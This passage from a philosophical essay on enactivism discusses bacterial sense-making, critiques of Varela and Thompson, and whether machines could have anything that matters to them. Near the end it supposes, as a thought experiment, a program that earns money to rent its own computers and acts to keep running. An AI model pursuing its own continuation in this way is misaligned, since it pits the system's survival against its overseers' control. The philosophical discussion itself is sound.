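Still, the model shows only that such a mechanism is possible. The cells don't produce their own membranes. They respond to the amount of catalyst, not to whether it is rising or falling, so under a strict reading of Di Paolo's definition they do not distinguish tendencies. And the programmers chose the rule that more catalyst means more tumbling. With the opposite rule, the cells would have moved around where food was plentiful and stopped where it was scarce. A metabolism can therefore provide information about how the cell is doing, but something else, such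 as natural selection or a designer, must connect that information to the right movement.

There is evidence that some real bacteria link metabolism to movement. Chemicals related to the attractants of the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* do not attract it if it cannot metabolize them, and blocking its metabolism of one attractant stops its attraction to that one alone. Egbert and colleagues also cite later work in which *E. coli* swam towards glycerol, one of the foods that Adler had found unattractive. *E. coli* seems to use both a mechanism that depends on metabolism and one that doesn't. In the simulations in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert 2013), basic versions of each failed to keep a cell alive in some situations, and a simple switch could combine the two.

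So Varela's sugar example fits some bacteria much better than others. In bacteria whose metabolism affects their movement, the cell's current needs help determine what it approaches. Other bacteria have receptors that work independently of metabolism. Sugar can still be good for these cells, but moving towards it doesn't show that they have registered that it is good for them.

### From cells to people

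Enactivists have also extended sense-making to social life. In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo argued that people often make sense of things together in ways they could not alone. One of their examples is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Each wants to get past, but their movements become coordinated and keep the encounter going. De Jaegher and Di Paolo concluded that an interaction can acquire a degree of autonomy, as long as the participants remain autonomous too, and that it can change what each of them understands and intends.

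*Sensorimotor Life* (2017), by Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran, applies the idea to habits and skills. These can support one another in a network that tends to preserve itself, much as the reactions in a cell do. An action can then be good or bad for the network as well as for the body. This partly resolves the difficulty left by Varela's comparison of the nervous system to a cell, since it gives the loop of movement and sensation its own norms. *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), by Di Paolo, Elena Clare Cuffari and De Jaegher, treats language as another form of participatory sense-making, in which people take up, resist and rework what others say.

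These extensions loosen the link between significance and survival. A smoker's habit can sustain itself while it damages the smoker's lungs, so a cigarette may be good for the habit and bad for the organism. It was clear what had to continue in the case of a bacterium, but for a person there are several candidates.

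## Whether the significance is the organism's own, and whether a machine could have it

Varela and his critics agree that a bacterium swims towards sugar and dies without food, but they disagree about whether the sugar's significance belongs to the bacterium or only to the biologist's description. Varela came to accept that organisms have intrinsic purposes, whereas Maturana held that they have no goals and that observers read goals into them.

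### The circle and the arrow

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, sided with Maturana on one limited point. People don't suppose that a river has plans or that a candle flame values oxygen, so enactivists who describe bacteria in such terms need to explain what makes bacteria different. In their reconstruction, Thompson's answer is that a bacterium forms a closed loop with its surroundings and responds to only some of what is there.

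Enactivists and followers of Maturana both accept that movement and sensation form such a loop, and that it has no natural starting point. Villalobos and Ward conclude that it has no end or direction either. Every part of the loop does the same thing, passing activity on to the next, so nothing in the loop itself makes the water the part at which the rest is directed. They argue that the observer sees the cell as directed towards the water because the observer is on that side of the loop, outside the cell, just as whether a moving object is approaching or receding depends on where somebody stands.

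Selective response doesn't supply a direction either. Oxygen sustains a candle flame and nitrogen and argon don't, yet nobody concludes that the flame is looking for oxygen. Likewise, water in a mug takes up material from tea leaves but not from the bag. Villalobos and Ward allow that a closed loop and selective response might together amount to directedness even though neither does alone, but they ask enactivists to explain why the combination would.

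They also question Thompson's contrast between organisms, which determine themselves, and cash machines, which people control from outside. For Maturana, every physical system determines its own changes, so self-determination in this sense can't distinguish living things from other systems. Pressing a button starts a tape recorder, for example, but the recorder's structure determines what happens next.

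Villalobos and Ward conclude only that purposes don't follow from the loop. They don't claim to have shown that organisms lack purposes, and they leave open that enactivists might justify attributing purposes to organisms in some other way.

### Replies to the circle argument

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that a loop of movement and sensation is enough for a point of view. But Varela's argument about the bacterium starts with self-production, which is asymmetrical. The cell makes its membrane and enzymes but not the sugar in the water, and this difference between the cell and the water doesn't depend on the observer.

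Still, a difference between inside and outside does not by itself provide a direction, so the candle remains a problem. A flame, too, maintains some of the conditions for its own burning, since its heat melts and vaporizes more wax. The best reply is Di Paolo's adaptivity. Some bacteria detect worsening conditions and change course, whereas a flame running out of oxygen does nothing to correct the shortage. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but choose not to examine it, although Di Paolo had proposed it ten years earlier. Their candle example is therefore a stronger objection to Varela's 1997 version of the theory than to later ones.

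Thompson had worried about the same symmetry since the late 1980s. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, he recalls that whenever Varela wrote that an organism enacts its world, Thompson tried to change the sentence to say that the coupling of organism and environment enacts it. By 2011 he accepted that the bacterium and the sucrose influence each other. But he thought that the organism also regulates how they interact, which its environment typically does not do. He compared this to a bird gliding on the wind. Waves and soap bubbles hold together for a while, but they don't regulate how their surroundings affect them according to any norm.

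Thermostats do regulate, however. Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, observes that the sugar-seeking cell of enactivist writing is formally not very different from a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile. They differ in where their targets come from. A user sets the thermostat's temperature and a programmer selects the missile's target, but the cell seems to aim at its own continued existence. Cummins adds that somebody has to pick the cell out as an individual before describing it this way. In 1979, Varela had similarly treated talk of purpose as shorthand that lets observers skip most of a long chain of causes.

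But not everything observers find by drawing a distinction depends on them. A bacterium without food dies whether or not anyone is watching. The remaining dispute is whether its death is bad for the bacterium or simply what happens next. Adaptivity explains how a cell can act differently as death approaches, but critics can accept that explanation without agreeing that death is bad for the cell.

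Villalobos and Ward later accused enactivists of anthropomorphism in a 2016 paper, which drew several replies. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* objects that they overlooked enactivism's attempt to justify purpose scientifically. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous, and that Villalobos and Ward's own Maturana-inspired view is open to the same charge.

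### Words made for conscious experience

Kee (2020), in *The Surplus of Signification*, makes a narrower objection to how Thompson, following Jonas, applies the vocabulary of phenomenology to single cells. Phenomenologists developed that vocabulary to describe conscious experience, but Thompson thinks cells are probably not conscious. Kee's argument is "no phenomenality, no phenomenology", meaning that if cells are not conscious, the vocabulary has nothing to describe.

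Kee supports this by tracing the word "surplus". In a lecture course of 1957–58, the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty said that an animal's behaviours "deposit a surplus of signification on the surface of objects". Thompson quoted the remark in 2011 and said that it also applied to bacteria, whose tumbling and swimming deposit a surplus on molecules. But Merleau-Ponty was explaining the views of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, without saying whether he shared them. The passage also concerns higher animals, whose nervous systems contain a counterpart of their surroundings, whereas a lower animal such as a sea anemone forms a "closed unity" with its world. In lectures a few years earlier, Merleau-Ponty had called it an error to explain single-celled organisms with categories taken from human behaviour.

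Varela's phrase is so similar that he may have taken it from Merleau-Ponty, but Kee could not establish whether he did. The history also does not settle whether the description fits bacteria, because Thompson presented the claim about bacteria as an extension of Merleau-Ponty's remark, not as Merleau-Ponty's opinion. It does show, though, that Merleau-Ponty is a poor authority for the extension.

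Kee illustrates the surplus with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that uses a stick to reach bananas gives the stick a meaning it did not have before. Merleau-Ponty thought the stick had to be in view of the goal, but the primatologist Frans de Waal describes a chimpanzee that carried a fifteen-pound stone more than half a kilometre to a palm tree, where it used the stone to crack nuts. A bacterium responding to sugar, by contrast, doesn't find a use for something that was irrelevant to it before.

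By 2011 Thompson had conceded part of the point. He wrote that a single cell makes sense of its surroundings but isn't cognitive, if being cognitive means being directed at objects in the phenomenologists' full sense. Kee asks in what sense such a cell could still add a surplus to anything. One answer is that sugar helps the cell continue and that the cell regulates itself accordingly. That is a respectable biological claim, but Varela wanted much more, since he meant to explain intentionality as phenomenologists understood it.

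### Directedness without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their position radical enactivism, accept that simple organisms can be directed at things but deny that this directedness has content. A state has content, in their sense, only if it represents things as being a certain way, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate. They think content appears late, with language and shared practices. On this view, a bacterium can respond to sugar without anything in the cell meaning that sugar is food, and terms such as "sense-making" suggest more than the facts support.

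Thompson can accept much of this, because he defines intentionality in terms of acts that have direction, not states that have content. Varela is more open to the criticism, because he wrote of "semantic values" and an "interpretative dimension", which sound like content. If a bacterium swam towards a molecule it couldn't digest, its attempt would fail, much as a key fails to open the wrong lock, but nothing in the attempt would be false.

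Kee calls radical enactivism's division between minds with content and minds without it "uncomfortably stark", and its supporters have to explain how children or our ancestors moved from the second kind to the first. However, Villalobos and Ward exempt Hutto and Myin's radical enactivism from the circle argument because it does not rest on self-production.

### Varela's two predictions

Varela drew two consequences from his theory and called both falsifiable. One was that nobody will understand a level of life until they identify the mechanism that gives it its identity, so he inferred that "all functionalist approaches will fail". The other was that there can be no disembodied theory of life, because an organism's history and contingent circumstances are inseparable from its existence. Simulations could therefore help researchers but could not reconstitute a living thing.

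Varela rejected functionalism, by which he meant reproducing a function or property of life or mind and treating its appearance as success, whatever produces it. He named the artificial life researcher Christopher Langton and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as examples. A functionalist could reply that Varela was nearly one himself, since his definition of autopoiesis doesn't specify materials. Varela also rejected what he called physicalism, which relies on a physical or molecular description and leaves out organization.

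The disagreement is over what researchers have to copy from living things. A robot that repairs a scratch in its casing with glue from a cartridge reproduces a function of living skin. Varela would ask whether the robot makes the glue, the cartridge and the rest of itself. His theory allows for artificial life, provided that the system produces itself.

The 1974 simulation fits this poorly. Its links and catalyst are states in a computer's memory, and the computer would keep running if the ring fell apart. Thompson notes that the simulation also conflicts with an argument he and Varela made later. They argued that in real cells the whole constrains its parts, whereas in a cellular automaton every square follows local rules and the larger pattern is arguably only "in the eye of the observer". If so, the simulated ring depends on an observer, as Maturana's followers say the purposes of bacteria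 do.

### Whether programs can perform well

Varela also wrote that the paradigm of the digital computer program "will not do for biology, nor for AI". He may have meant that programs would perform badly, or that nothing would matter to them however well they performed. Either claim could be true without the other, and he gave some support to each.

The case for performance comes from robotics. Varela approved of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who blamed the failures of artificial intelligence on abstraction, by which he meant leaving out perception and movement. Brooks's robots had no central model of the world. Instead, they had several layers of control, each linking sensing directly to action, and Brooks described the result as "a collection of competing behaviors". Varela took this as support for his view that intelligence resides in embodiment. He thought the problems that abstraction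 could not solve were typically those of perceiving and moving about in environments that nobody had specified in advance.

This has not held up as a forecast about performance. Language models, which run on digital computers, write working software and hold long conversations. Varela might have classed those as problems that abstraction can solve. Driverless taxis are a harder case for him because they also run on digital programs, yet they perceive and steer through traffic situations that no programmer could list beforehand.

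Varela's defenders can answer that he was attacking programs built from hand-written rules. These systems learn from large amounts of data, and their abilities are spread over many simple units, which is closer to his picture of the brain. A self-driving taxi also has a body and a location. This is a reasonable defence of his views on distributed processing and embodiment, but it doesn't support his claim that competence requires a self-produced identity, because neither the taxis nor Brooks's robots produce themselves. Brooks even said that the coherence of a robot's behaviour exists only for an observer. Varela quotes this remark with approval, though by his own Proposition 1 it would mean that the robot has no identity of its own.

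### Whether life is computable

Thompson considers a more general reason to doubt that a computer could reproduce life. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen asked what produces each process in a system. Tracing these causes in a machine soon leads to something outside it, such as a factory or an engineer. Rosen argued that in an organism, every process that makes something is itself produced by another process inside the organism.

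Rosen modelled this with what he called metabolism-repair systems. Metabolism, f, turns nutrients a into products b. A repair process, Φ, uses those products to make f again, and another process, β, uses f to make Φ:

f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f, β(f) = Φ

Rosen closed the system by having the products b serve as β, so that nothing outside the system has to supply it. He argued that no Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, can simulate a system closed in this way. In 2003 Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues argued that autopoietic systems are a subset of Rosen's metabolism-repair systems, which need not make their own boundary. Thompson said only that if both arguments are right, no program can fully capture a living cell, and the 1974 simulation could not have captured autopoiesis.

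The condition is disputed. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language for computation in which functions can operate on functions, including themselves. They concluded that closure alone does not prevent computer simulation, though they allowed that other features of cells might.

Even if Rosen is right, his result limits simulations, not all artificial life. A chemist who assembled a working cell from bottled ingredients would not have to simulate it first. If Rosen is wrong and a bacterium can be simulated perfectly, the simulation still would not use up any sugar.

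### Whether anything could matter to a machine

Di Paolo has pointed out that a robot can act scared without being scared. Suppose engineers program a robot to back away from loud noises. It may do this reliably and convincingly, but the engineers decided that noise was bad, and the noise doesn't threaten anything the robot itself maintains.

Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, identifies a cognitive system by its operational closure, and holds that this closure allows the system to regulate its encounters by a norm of its own. He doesn't restrict this to cells. He asks whether habits might count as autonomous identities beyond the organism's body, and he draws lessons for robotics from models that adapt to distorted vision by keeping their own internal activity stable. If a self-sustaining habit is enough, a robot without a metabolism could have something of its own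 to maintain, but significance would then no longer have much to do with staying alive.

A language model in ordinary use has neither a metabolism nor a habit that sustains itself in this way. Its answers don't rebuild the model or the chips it runs on. Engineers and power stations keep it running, and a bad answer doesn't endanger anything the model itself maintains. By the enactivist standard, nothing matters to the model, however good its answers are.

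A harder case for enactivists would be a program that earned money online to rent the computers it ran on, monitored its balance, and looked for better-paid work when the balance fell. It would stop running without an income and would act to prevent that, so it would have much of what Di Paolo means by adaptivity. It would buy its components instead of making them, but people also need vitamins that their bodies can't make.

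Enactivists can reply that the program is not precarious. Thompson, following Di Paolo, calls a process precarious if it would run down without the network it belongs to, even under otherwise identical physical conditions. The contents of a cell drift apart when someone breaks it open, whereas the file of a program that runs out of money can sit unchanged on a disk until somebody pays to restart it. Frozen bacteria can also revive, but they need a freezer to keep them intact.

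This reply may not be enough, because a programmer could make the program delete itself when its balance reached zero. The program would then be fragile, but few people would think that one added line of code had made its income matter to it. Enactivists could answer that the programmer imposed this fragility, whereas a cell is fragile because of the molecules it is made of. But that answer makes the materials important, and Varela had tried to define life without essential reference to them.
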